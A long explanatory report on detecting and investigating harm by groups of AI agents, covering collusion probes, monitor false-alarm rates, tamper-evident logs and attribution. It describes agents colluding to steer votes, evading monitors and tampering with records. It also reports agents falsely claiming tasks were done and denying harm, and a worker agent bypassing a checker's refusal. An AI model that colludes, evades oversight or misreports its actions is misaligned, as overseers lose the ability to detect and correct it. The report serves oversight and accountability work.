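They tested this on simulated blackjack games in which agents secretly shared information about the cards through public signals. Without examples of the signalling, language models that read the transcripts couldn't separate colluding groups from honest ones. The best probe method for each of four models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen guilty case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

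These results are impressive, but no one method was best on every task, and a company would have to choose its method before knowing which kind of collusion it faced. Rose and colleagues also tried environments where agents colluded without being told to. In one of these, only 2 of 229 collusive episodes contained any explicit mention of the coordination, and the probes' success carried over only partly.

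Mohsin and Rahman ran a more demanding test in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026). Groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 episodes, some agents had secret instructions to steer the group towards the wrong option. Another 1,900 episodes were innocent, including some in which agents received the same instructions but refused them.

A detector's measured performance depends heavily on when it is tested. A trivial rule that flagged any vote for the wrong option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it. For the payments company, a detector like that would work only after the money was gone.

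Mohsin and Rahman therefore compared detectors before the vote, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 1% of innocent episodes.

| Detector | Attempts caught before the vote |
|---|---|
| Language model reading the discussion (Qwen3-14B) | 10% |
| Language model reading the discussion (Mistral-Small-24B) | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents that freely chose whether to collude | 45% |
| Best probe trained on agents with instructions to collude | 86% |

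To combine the agents' scores, one of their methods considers every possible group of suspects. It subtracts the average score of the other agents from the suspects' average, then adjusts for group size:

S = (suspects' average − others' average) / √(1/number of suspects + 1/number of others)

Suppose the planner and worker A score 0, while worker B and the checker score 3. For worker B and the checker together, S = (3 − 0)/√(1/2 + 1/2) = 3. For worker B alone, S = (3 − 1)/√(1 + 1/3), or about 1.7. The method would therefore select worker B and the checker as the suspects.

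This method caught 76% of attempts, fewer than the 86% caught by taking the highest individual score. But it can name a group of any size, and in these tests the suspects it named matched the actual colluders.

However, the best probe mostly detected that an agent had received the instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions from the text and recalculated the activations, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It also flagged 59% of episodes in which the instructed agents made no private deal and didn't vote for the wrong option. An alarm from this probe is therefore weak evidence that an agent has decided to act.

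Probes may still be useful where nobody can find the instructions. In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman trained the collusive goal into the model, without mentioning collusion in any prompt, and the probes detected those agents with an AUROC of 0.995. But a probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents its model from another firm usually can't get.

### Why most alarms can be false

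Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when attempts are rare. Suppose the payments company runs its agents 100,000 times, and 100 of those runs contain an attempt. A monitor that catches 90% of attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

- **True alarms:** 90% of 100 is 90.
- **False alarms:** 1% of 99,900 is 999.
- **Share of alarms that are right:** 90/(90 + 999) is about 8%.

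The monitor also misses 10 attempts. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 1,089 alarms would take a person about 180 hours. At the 5% false-alarm rate that METR used in its tests, the company would get 4,995 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of alarms would flag real attempts.

An alarm still raises the chance that a run contained an attempt from 0.1% to about 8%. This justifies looking at the run but doesn't establish that the agent misbehaved.

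The calculation also assumes that 1% is the false-alarm rate for a whole run, but a live monitor may check the agent after every step. If it wrongly flags 1% of innocent steps, and the errors are independent, an innocent run of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

Rose and colleagues describe a way to limit false alarms. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each step, it multiplies the score by the probability of the observation if the agents are colluding, divided by its probability if they aren't. It raises an alarm only when the score reaches 100. Four consecutive observations that are each three times as likely under collusion bring the score to 81, and a fifth brings it to 243, which triggers the alarm. The chance that a run without collusion ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the run lasts.

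That guarantee requires an accurate model of how innocent agents behave, and it can fail in versions that search for the most suspicious group. It also wouldn't remove the base-rate problem, because 1% of 99,900 innocent runs is still 999.

### What a second signal adds

The company could add a second monitor with the same accuracy and act only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both will flag 81 of the 100 attempts (90% of 90) and about 10 innocent runs (1% of 999). About 89% of these joint alarms would be right, though the company would miss 19 attempts instead of 10.

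Investigating whenever either monitor raises an alarm would instead catch 99 attempts, but with nearly twice as many false alarms. The benefit of each rule depends on how often the monitors make the same mistakes.

| Rule | Attempts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Both must flag; independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Both must flag; half of each monitor's false alarms coincide | 81 | 500 | 14% |
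| Either may flag; independent errors | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Either may flag; both miss the same 10 attempts | 90 | 1,988 | 4% |

Both monitors might raise the same false alarms if they react to any new bank account, including genuine ones. In the final row, the monitors share a blind spot, so the second catches no additional attempts, but the company still has to review the second monitor's false alarms.

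Mohsin and Rahman found that in 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote. A second language model reading the same discussion would have little more evidence to find than the first. The best probe caught 77% of these attempts because it used activations instead of the discussion, though in most of them it was probably detecting the secret instructions.

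Similarly, the payments company's checker compares the transfer with the forged email that misled worker A, so its approval adds almost no evidence. A call to the supplier on a number the company already had would be a much better second signal.

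## Can the record itself be trusted?

The alarms and monitors described so far, and any later investigation, all depend on a record that the suspects may have produced. In the malicious-operator version of the payments case, the employee who put his own account number into the agents' instructions might also manage the company's logs.

In HANSARD, Sardianos and colleagues assume from the start that the record may not be trustworthy. They consider an outside attacker who plants text for the agents to read but never touches the logs, and an agent that expects an investigation and writes excuses in advance. Their hardest case is a dishonest recorder, which can leave out, reorder or invent entries. Keeping the recorders out of the agents' reach helps against the agent but not against a dishonest recorder.

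### An older version of the problem

Distributed computing had this problem well before AI agents. When several organisations run parts of one network, any machine may be broken, hacked or run by someone dishonest, and whoever runs a machine also controls its log. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a working system in which each machine keeps its own log but can't change it unnoticed.

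When a machine sends a message, it logs the message and attaches a signed statement that commits it to that entry and all earlier entries in its log. The receiving machine also logs the message and returns its own signed statement. Each side then has proof that the other recorded the exchange.

Every machine also has witnesses, which are other machines that regularly ask for its log. A witness feeds the logged inputs into a clean copy of the same software and compares the results with the logged outputs. If they differ, the witness has proof, which anyone can check, that the machine is faulty. If the machine doesn't hand over its log, the witness can only suspect a fault, because a slow network could also be the cause. The machine can clear itself later by responding.

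The rerun works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input, and language models often don't. Du and Chen (2026) also point out in *Audita*, a proposal for auditing groups of agents and robots, that a language-model agent has no reference version to compare it with. So PeerReview's signed logs carry over to AI agents more easily than its automatic check of behaviour.

### Signatures, hashes and counters

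A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The author signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact text, but it doesn't show that the text is true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Similarly, worker A could sign a message saying that the supplier's email contained one account number when it contained another.

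A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of text. Changing the text changes the hash, and with a good hash function, finding a second text with the same hash is impractical. In a hash chain, the software computes each log entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so each hash depends on the whole log up to that point.

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. Publishing the root commits the company to every entry in the log. The company can later prove that an entry was in the log by revealing about 20 hashes, even if the root covers a million entries. A court could see the checker's refusal this way without seeing anything else in the log.

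Sequence numbers are the counters that HANSARD's recorders keep for each channel. Suppose the log of the channel between worker B and the checker has five entries. Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, so this example uses two-digit ones. To get each new hash, we multiply the previous hash by 3, add a number that stands for the message, and keep the last two digits.

| No. | Message | Number for the message | Hash |
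|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker B: "Please approve $40,000 to account 2208." | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Checker: "Refused. 2208 is not on the approved list." | 45 | 3 × 12 + 45 = 81 |
| 3 | Worker B: "2208 is on the approved list." | 30 | 3 × 81 + 30 = 273, so 73 |
| 4 | Checker: "Approved." | 8 | 3 × 73 + 8 = 227, so 27 |
| 5 | Worker B: "Sent." | 51 | 3 × 27 + 51 = 132, so 32 |

Someone then deletes entry 2, which makes the payment look routine, and changes entry 4 to "Approved after phoning the supplier", which raises its number from 8 to 9. An auditor recomputes the hashes. Entry 3 now follows entry 1, so its hash should be 3 × 12 + 30 = 66, but the log has 73. Entry 4's hash should be 3 × 73 + 9 = 228, which reduces to 28, but the log has 27.

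| Device | Does it expose the change to entry 4? | Does it expose the deletion of entry 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on each message | Yes: the checker's signature doesn't fit the new words | No: the other messages' signatures are unaffected |
| Sequence numbers | No: entry 4 is still number 4 | Yes: the log runs 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Hash chain | Yes: 28 instead of 27 | Yes: 66 instead of 73 |
| Merkle root published earlier | Yes: the new root differs | Yes: the new root differs |

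Both changes break the hash chain, but the break doesn't distinguish the deletion from the edit. The gap in the sequence numbers shows that entry 2 is missing, and the signature shows that the checker didn't sign the new version of entry 4.

The chain and the numbers don't protect against someone who can replace them along with the entries. The company therefore has to store a recent hash or Merkle root somewhere that person can't reach, and do so before anyone has a reason to change the log. As Nian and colleagues note, investigators can't add this protection afterwards.

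This protection adds little overhead. Du and Chen report 393 bytes per signed message, and Aegis, the tool-call checker described earlier, already signs and chains its records. Even so, when Nian and colleagues surveyed related work, they found only two approaches that gave records any protection of this kind.

### A log can be intact and still incomplete

A log has integrity if no recorded entry has been altered, and it is complete if no entry is missing. Sardianos and colleagues say that tamper-evident logging proves integrity but not completeness.

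Nian and colleagues rank records on a four-step scale: no protection, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. The scale is useful for judging integrity, but even a signed log could lack the checker's refusal if the recorder never received it.

Sequence numbers help show whether a log is complete if they are consecutive, because a gap is then evidence of a missing entry. PeerReview allows gaps so that timestamps can serve as sequence numbers, and relies on the exchange of signed statements instead. If the receiver of a message later removes it from its log, the sender still has the receiver's signed statement that the entry existed.

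None of these methods covers a channel that isn't logged. Suppose worker A types the wrong account number into a shared spreadsheet that the company never connected to its logging system, and worker B reads it there. The workers exchange no messages, so no message number is missing, and every signature and hash is valid. An auditor could confirm that the log is intact and complete and still wrongly conclude that worker B made up the account number.

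The readiness profile that Sardianos and colleagues propose should list such channels, but it can include only those somebody has thought of. It wouldn't have included the channels OpenAI's agents built between their sandboxes.

### Why it helps if others hold some of the evidence

A dishonest recorder could keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show them to different people. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that has 10 units of a resource, such as storage space, to lend. It grants 8 units to one customer and 5 to another. Each grant looks proper to the customer who receives it. The customers would have to compare their grants to discover that the machine has promised 13 units.

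PeerReview automates the comparison. The customers pass the machine's signed statements to its witnesses, who demand a single continuous log containing every entry those statements refer to. A machine that has kept two logs can't produce such a log.

Sardianos and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents. They argue that evidence from inside one organisation can't defeat a dishonest recorder. Evidence from other organisations can't stop the dishonesty either, but it can reveal a contradiction. In the payments case, the bank has its own record of the $40,000 going to account 2208. If the company's log shows a different account, at least one of the records is wrong. But the bank never saw the checker's refusal, so its records can't reveal that entry 2 is missing.

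Outsiders can also protect the record of events they didn't see by holding the root. Du and Chen propose that the operator, its vendors and its insurer all co-sign the root for each period, so that none of them can rewrite the history alone. The payments company's insurer could do this without reading any emails, because the root reveals nothing about their contents. If most of the co-signers are honest, an auditor who never saw the original log can check whether somebody has changed it.

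The number of witnesses needed depends on how many might be faulty. PeerReview requires at least one honest witness for each faulty machine. Suppose 10% of machines are faulty and each machine has four randomly chosen witnesses. The chance that all four are faulty is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. In a network of 100 machines, the chance that at least one machine has only faulty witnesses is about 1%. With 1,000 machines, five witnesses each keep that chance at about 1%.

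This calculation assumes that the witnesses fail independently. If they all run on one hosting company's servers, a single break-in could compromise all of them, and four witnesses would be little better than one.

The best witnesses are organisations with different interests, but they are also the hardest to bring together. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel write in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that administrators of a shared system may be business competitors who are reluctant to share information. The payments company can't assume that its bank or model provider will agree to join such a scheme.

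### What Audita guarantees about a damaged record

Audita combines these devices with a method for grading responsibility. Du and Chen use "principal" for any accountable party, including agents, so their results apply to agents as well as people.

Each message in their system names its author, lists the earlier messages it acts on, states its intended effect and carries the author's signature. At the end of each fixed period, the recorder seals the messages under a Merkle root. After an incident, the software sorts the entries into three groups:

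- **Certified:** the entry passes every check.
- **Suspect:** the entry is present but fails a check.
- **Missing:** a certified message, a receipt or a seal refers to the entry, but it is gone.

Audita grades each party's causal involvement from 0 to 1 and reports it as a range. The lower end is the involvement that the certified evidence establishes, whatever happened to the missing entries. Du and Chen prove that forged entries can't change the range, because they fail the checks and are never certified. They also prove that deleting entries can't raise the lower end for a party whose own messages all pass the checks.

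Suppose two copies of worker A each send worker B the wrong account number, and either message would have been enough to misdirect the payment. Audita grades each copy ½. Someone then deletes the second copy's message from a sealed log. The ranges change as follows:

| | Before the deletion | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First copy of worker A | ½ | ½ to 1 |
| Second copy of worker A | ½ | 0 to ½ |

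The upper end of the first copy's range rises because the surviving evidence no longer rules out that it acted alone. Its lower end stays at ½. The deletion doesn't clear the second copy, whose upper end also stays at ½. Destroying evidence therefore creates uncertainty, but Audita flags the missing message and identifies the second copy as its author. Still, a careless reader who looked only at the upper ends would now think the first copy was more to blame than before.

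The proofs assume that nobody can forge a signature or find two texts with the same hash. They also assume that the recorder had already sealed the deleted message, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything that disappears before the period closes. Finally, they assume that the seal preserves each author's identity, since otherwise nobody could tell whose message was missing.

Another assumption is that nobody has stolen a key. If the employee who maintains the agents gets hold of worker B's private key, he can sign a message as worker B, and it will pass every check. That could be worse than having no signatures, because investigators would have good reason to believe the forged message. Du and Chen leave the protection of keys to existing practice. HANSARD's recorders would keep their keys in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the computer's hardware, which should make theft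 harder.

The guarantees cover changes to the record, but an agent with a valid key can still implicate an innocent agent through its actions. For example, it could send a harmful command only if the innocent agent sends a routine message first. That message would then be a but-for cause of the harm, and the log would correctly show this. Audita can still show that the innocent agent broke no rule.

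Finally, Audita assumes that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record in a simulation, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, though Audita never assigned any agent too much. That last result is encouraging but would be a poor guide to the spreadsheet case, where a human investigator might still blame worker B.

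### Agents' accounts of their own actions

A sealed log can prove that an agent wrote "I deleted the email", but not that the email is gone. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) reports several cases in which an agent's claim did not match the actual state of the system. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, file storage and control of a computer, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

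One researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. In another case, a researcher asked an agent called Jarvis for all the emails from a 12-hour period. Jarvis listed six, then 18 when the researcher asked it to cross-check.

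These cases can't show how often agents give false reports, and Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate it. The rebuilt incidents described earlier are a better guide. In those, models' closing messages often left out or denied the harm.

An agent's admission is not much more reliable than its denial. A researcher who was trying to extract other people's emails from Ash accused it of violating privacy. Ash apologised, then gave the same researcher a list of 124 emails. Worker B may also apologise if an investigator accuses it of sending money to the wrong account, even if it copied the account number exactly as it received it.

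An agent's memory may be no more independent as evidence than its messages. The agents in this study could edit their own memory files and operating instructions. An investigator who found a note in worker A's memory saying "supplier confirmed the new account by phone" would still need the phone records to check that the call took place.

She could at least check that note against something. An agent's explanation of why it acted is much harder to check. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what determined its behaviour. They also cite a 2025 warning by Korbak and colleagues that reasoning becomes a less reliable guide when training rewards a model for satisfying a monitor.

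HANSARD therefore stores an agent's explanation but never treats it as evidence of a causal link. If worker A writes that it changed the account number because of the forged email, the investigator still has to rerun the episode without the email to see whether worker A still changes the number.

Audita gives agents' statements more weight. When an agent lists an earlier message as one it acted on, Du and Chen treat the listing as an admission that the message influenced the agent. But they also require a rerun before reporting a cause, so in practice the two designs require similar proof.

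HANSARD's rule seems right for a finding of cause, but investigators would miss a lot if they ignored explanations while looking for the cause. Worker A's mailbox may contain thousands of emails, and investigators could use the worker's reasoning to choose which one to remove in a rerun. Reasoning can also reveal a plan early, as METR's simulated attack at Anthropic suggested.

Intent is harder to establish, because a rerun can't settle it. A rerun might show that worker B wouldn't have edited the approved list without the five o'clock deadline, but not whether worker B understood that the checker's refusal was meant to stop the payment. METR's overreach score depends partly on what an agent knew, and the agent's own words may be the only direct evidence of that. Those words deserve more weight if the agent wrote them before it acted and then did what they described. An explanation that worker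 B gives after the supplier complains deserves very little weight.

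## How can an action be traced to an agent and to the person behind it?

Even a log that provably hasn't been altered may not show who was behind an action. To trace the missing $40,000 to a person, an investigator has to use records to link the transfer to the credential (the password or key) that authorised it, then to the agent instance that used the credential, the agent that delegated the task, the operator who configured and ran the agents, and the human principal who wanted the work done.

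### From the transfer to the manager

With good records, each link is a simple lookup. Suppose worker B sent the money on Tuesday afternoon.

| Link | Record needed | What it shows in the payments case |
|---|---|---|
| Effect to credential | The bank's record | Key 14 authorised the $40,000 transfer to account 2208 at 4:52 pm |
| Credential to instance | A register of keys | Key 14 belonged to the copy of worker B that started at 4:30 pm |
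| Instance to delegating agent | The delegation record | The planner gave that copy the invoice and the five o'clock deadline |
| Delegating agent to operator | The change log | An employee set up the planner and last edited its instructions on Monday |
| Operator to human principal | Work orders and approvals | The finance manager asked for every invoice to be paid by Tuesday evening |

A shared credential breaks the chain near the start. If the planner and both workers use a clerk's login, the transfer in the bank's record could have come from any of the three agents or the clerk. The company may be able to trace it to worker B by matching the time of the transfer to B's tool calls. But if the company didn't log those calls, or two copies of worker B were sending payments in the same minute, it may never know which agent or copy sent the transfer.

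An unlogged delegation breaks the chain at a later point. Suppose someone or something started a temporary copy of worker B to clear the backlog, and the copy sent the money and shut down. The copy's key identifies it, but the investigator can't tell whether the planner, worker B or the malicious employee gave it the account number. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which sub-agents keep running after someone shuts down their supervising agent. They recommend passing the shutdown signal down to every sub-agent and giving each sub-agent a time limit in case the signal fails.

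Even an unbroken chain doesn't establish fault, because it would end at the finance manager in all six versions of the case, including the one where the employee entered his own account number.

### What survives on an ordinary computer

Few agents run with recording tools designed for investigators. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what a standard installation of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, leaves on disk. They installed one version on a Linux virtual machine, carried out one action at a time, and copied the whole disk after each. They then compared consecutive copies to see which files each action had changed. They also read the source code and checked the recovered data against what they had typed in.

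| Surviving record | What it can establish | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The user's messages, the model's visible reasoning, and each tool call and result | Deleting a session only renames the file |
| Header on a Telegram message | The sender's name, account number and time of sending | As long as the transcript |
| Runtime log | Tool calls, which an investigator can compare with the transcript | OpenClaw removes files older than 24 hours, usually at its next start |
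| Register of sub-agents | Which sub-agent ran, for what task and when | An hour by default, or less |
| History of scheduled tasks | Actions that had no user message just before them | Not tested |
| Old copies of the settings | Which model, channels and permissions were probably in force | Not tested |

The system left a lot of evidence even though nobody prepared it for an investigation. The transcript is the most useful record, but some of the records that could confirm it disappear quickly. For example, a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript. If the supplier complains after 45 days, the runtime log will probably be gone.

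When an OpenClaw agent delegates a task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the instruction as coming from the "user", so an investigator who read only that file might conclude that a person had ordered the transfer. To find the real source, she would need the parent agent's transcript, which records the call that started the sub-agent, or the session index, which may identify the parent.

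Some evidence was never on the disk. OpenClaw doesn't save the full text the model received at each step, and its notes and settings may have changed since. The model provider also decides how much of the model's reasoning to return, and often returns only a summary.

### Did the user ask for it?

Gruber and Hilgert work backwards through the transcript from the tool call to link an action to a request. The agent may have been responding to a user's message, a note in its memory, a scheduled task or its own earlier reasoning. They then place the action in one of four classes, which would apply to a payment agent as follows.

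| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Directly instructed | The clerk writes "Pay $40,000 to account 2208", and the agent does |
| Interpreted from an ambiguous instruction | The clerk writes "Pay the supplier", and the agent uses the account number in the newest email |
| Initiated by the agent | The clerk asks for a list of unpaid invoices, and the agent pays one |
| Indeterminate | The transcript shows the payment, but the messages before it are missing |

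These classes are useful because they separate what the clerk requested from what the agent added. But Gruber and Hilgert call this step interpretive, and they don't test whether different investigators would classify the same action in the same way. If the clerk wrote "Sort out the unpaid invoices", one investigator might call the payment an interpretation and another might say the agent initiated it. Scheduled tasks are also hard to classify, because a payment at three in the morning may have no message before it, but the clerk could have set up the schedule a month earlier.

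Even a complete record of a payment in the transcript doesn't prove that the clerk knew about it. With some models, OpenClaw passes on only the final answer and hides the reasoning and tool calls, so the clerk may never have seen the payment.

A missing file is weak evidence too, because the same request can leave different traces. When the researchers asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a list of things to check periodically. An investigator who found no scheduled task couldn't rule out a request for a reminder.

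The study covered one version of one assistant on one operating system, and it left out network traffic and the computer's working memory. File names and deletion times will differ in other setups, but missing context will probably still be a problem, since it comes from how agents assemble their input.

### Tracing an agent from the outside

An outsider has none of these files. Suppose the forged email in the payments case came from a fraudster's agent, and the agent is still answering replies. The supplier can read its messages but can't tell which company hosts the model or which customer is using it. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find that customer's account.

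An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, can plant a distinctive signal (a canary) in something the agent will read. For example, it could put a made-up reference code in a reply to a fraudster. It notes the time and asks model providers to search sessions active around then for the code. If a provider finds the code in its logs, it can look up the account.

This works very well when the operator isn't trying to hide. In the tests, a simple text search found every code that reached the model. Codes can get lost before then, for instance when software strips down a web page for the agent, so they work best in text that the agent is likely to keep.

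A careful fraudster could rewrite all incoming text before passing it to the model, which would destroy the code. For this case, Chocron and colleagues plant properties of the content, such as the writer's mood, topic or manner of speaking. The investigators secretly choose several properties from a list, which had 30 entries in the conversation tests. The provider reports a match if a classifier detects enough of them in one session. The table gives results for five planted properties. In the "targeted rewriting" column, the fraudster knows the full list but not which five the investigators chose.

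| What the agent was doing | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | After general rewriting | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

As with the monitors discussed earlier, most matches can be false. If a provider has 10,000 conversations active in the time window, an error rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches alongside the right one. Planting nine properties and requiring six for a match lowers the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the search then finds only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues also present the result as a shortlist for review, not an identification.

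Targeted rewriting was very effective against conversations with five properties. In a test with nine properties, the search still found 84.7% of marked conversations after rewriting. The rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and removed 27% of the numbers in them, which may deter a fraudster who needs his agent to get account numbers right.

These results come from experiments, and no real provider has run the search. A language model wrote the conversations, and the error rate for hacking exercises is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

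The method needs no help from the agent or its operator, but the provider must keep logs linked to accounts, recognise the body making the request and search honestly. It can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on his own computers. Planting a canary also works only while the agent is active. If the agent has stopped, investigators might be able to search for a long, unique passage it had read, if the provider still has the logs.

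The search ends at an account, which may not belong to the wrongdoer. If a forged email had hijacked worker A, the search would lead to the payments company. Still, even finding the provider would be progress. Chocron and colleagues note that in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the attack traffic. The two companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met.

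### Why default records often fail to identify the culprit

When agents from different firms work together, they use a protocol, a set of shared rules for finding one another and exchanging messages and results. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the records that three protocols keep by default are enough to identify the agent responsible for a harm. The protocols were A2A, which Google introduced; ANP, which is open-source; and BCS, from Ant Group, where several of the researchers work.

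The study built 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel, and ran them with three models. Both versions of a task had the same goal, agents and tools, but in the harmful version one legitimate participant misused something it was normally allowed to control, such as the description of its own services.

For each run that ended in harm, the researchers prepared two sets of records. One contained the protocol's default logs, and the other added the links between them: which agent had authority for the task, which agent actually received the message and by what route, which agent relied on it, and what changed as a result. The researchers gave both sets to the same language model to identify the culprits.

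The score, Audit-F1, combines precision (the share of named agents that are culprits) and recall (the share of culprits that the model named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose worker A is the only culprit. If the model names both workers, its precision is ½ and its recall is 1, so the score is (2 × ½ × 1) / (½ + 1), or about 67%. If it names only worker B, the score is 0. The researchers average the scores over all the cases.

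| Protocol | Default records, average | Default records, range over five kinds of attack | With added links, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 11.1–26.7% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 11.1–86.7% | 92.6% |

The range of 11.1% to 26.7% therefore describes A2A's default records, and results from the other two protocols show that it isn't a general success rate for agent logs. Each figure covers one kind of attack, with results combined across the three models. An average of 20% could mean that the model named exactly the right agent in one case out of five and only wrong agents in the rest.

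One of the finance tasks shows what the A2A records lacked. A $50,000 transfer needed approval from a compliance agent. Another agent, RouteAdvisor, suggested a different address for the approval request. The coordinating agent treated the suggestion as an instruction and sent the request there, and the reply changed the payment's status from "pending review" to "approved". The default records contained the messages and the final approval, but did not link the unauthorised address to RouteAdvisor's suggestion. With the added links, an investigator could attribute the suggestion to RouteAdvisor and the decision to follow it to the coordinating agent.

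The default A2A records were much more useful for detecting incidents than for identifying the agent responsible. In the A2A comparison, the model detected 85% of incidents from them. A company with such records would often know it had a problem without knowing which agent to stop.

ANP checks agents' identities carefully and logs those checks in detail, but it scored zero because its logs don't record which agent used a reply or what it did next. An investigator would know who had connected to whom but couldn't explain the harm. BCS scored higher because a central service records who belongs to each session and where messages go. Its score fell to 11.1% for attacks in which the wrong agent obtained a role, because the logs didn't record why the system had chosen that agent.

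Liu and colleagues designed both the attacks and the added records, so the 95.5% average with added links across all three protocols is probably higher than a company could expect in a real incident. The tests also excluded collusion and stolen credentials. The default logs came from particular implementations, so another company's A2A system might record more or less. The gain from adding links is more convincing than the exact scores, because the records with and without the links came from the same runs.

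### What an identifier or a signature can prove

An agent identifier can show the bank which instance made a request and which company runs it. Signed delegation can also show where the instance got its authority. The finance manager might sign a statement that the planner may pay invoices of up to $50,000 until Friday, and the planner might sign a narrower one that lets worker B pay this invoice. An investigator could follow the signatures from worker B to the manager and check that the $40,000 payment was within the limit. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the authority at each step, so that no agent inherits more than its task needs.

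A signature shows who signed a message, but not whether the message is true or whether the signer had authority over the matter. In another of Liu and colleagues' finance tasks, which is close to the payments case, a supplier has asked for a change of bank account. The phone call to confirm it is still pending, so the old account should stay in use. A legitimate participant called Harbor Supplier Services advertises itself as the place to check such changes. The coordinator chooses it, Harbor replies that the change is verified, and the payment agent correctly applies its rule and switches to the new account.

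Every identity in this example is genuine, but Harbor had no authority over the supplier's record. Liu and colleagues therefore let an agent use a message for an action only if the message is valid under the protocol and the task's rules allow that use. Signatures help check validity, but someone has to write down the task's rules before anyone can check whether they allow the use.

A signed delegation can also go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The signature on a $20,000 delegation would still be valid. The remedy is to check the agent's current authority immediately before it commits the money.

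An agent that lacks permission for an action may also ask an agent that has it to act. Reid and colleagues warn that language models are generally not trained to question the authority of whoever gives them instructions, so the second agent may comply. The bank would then see a valid request from an agent permitted to make it. An investigator needs the whole delegation record to discover that the request began with an agent that lacked permission.

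A signature also cannot show why an agent acted. In all six versions of the payments case, Worker B sends the money and its signature on the transfer would be valid.

### When the chain crosses organisations

Suppose the payments company buys its account lookups from another firm. The payments company's log shows that worker A sent request 881 at 4:40 pm. The lookup firm's log shows request 5520 from the payments company at 4:39, and another 30 requests from it within the minute. Both logs may be accurate, but without a shared reference number nobody can be sure which of the lookup firm's entries corresponds to request 881.

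Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. To fix it, they propose a shared identity system that links each agent to a principal whom the other organisations can verify, a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a signature from each organisation on its own part of the record. Signing commits each organisation to its account, so the lookup firm would find it harder to change its account later.

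Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this may not be enough. The ANP logs had good evidence of identity but were useless for finding the culprit. The shared log should therefore also record which agent relied on each message and what it did as a result.

The organisations also have to define the terms in their records the same way, or an investigator could join two logs correctly and still misread them. Reid and colleagues give "authorised" as an example of a field that two firms may interpret differently. To the lookup firm it might mean that the customer's login worked, and to the payments company that someone confirmed the account number.

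Firms that share a platform or a contract can make agent identities and record-keeping a condition of taking part, though identity systems from different vendors may not work together. On the open internet, nobody has the power to issue identities to every agent or make every operator keep records. An agent with a bad reputation may be able to return under a new name.

Card payments show how a central operator can help trace an action to an agent. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service called Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. The merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank can see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. In a dispute, that would establish that an agent made the purchase, but not whether the cardholder had asked for that particular item.

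### The privacy objection

One way to keep an action traceable to a person would be to require every agent to carry an identifier that leads to its owner. But every website and business the agent dealt with could then learn who had sent it. Someone who used an agent to ask about an illness or a debt would reveal their identity to each of them, and companies could combine those visits into a profile. A fraudster could use a stolen identity, so the rule might expose honest users more than dishonest ones.

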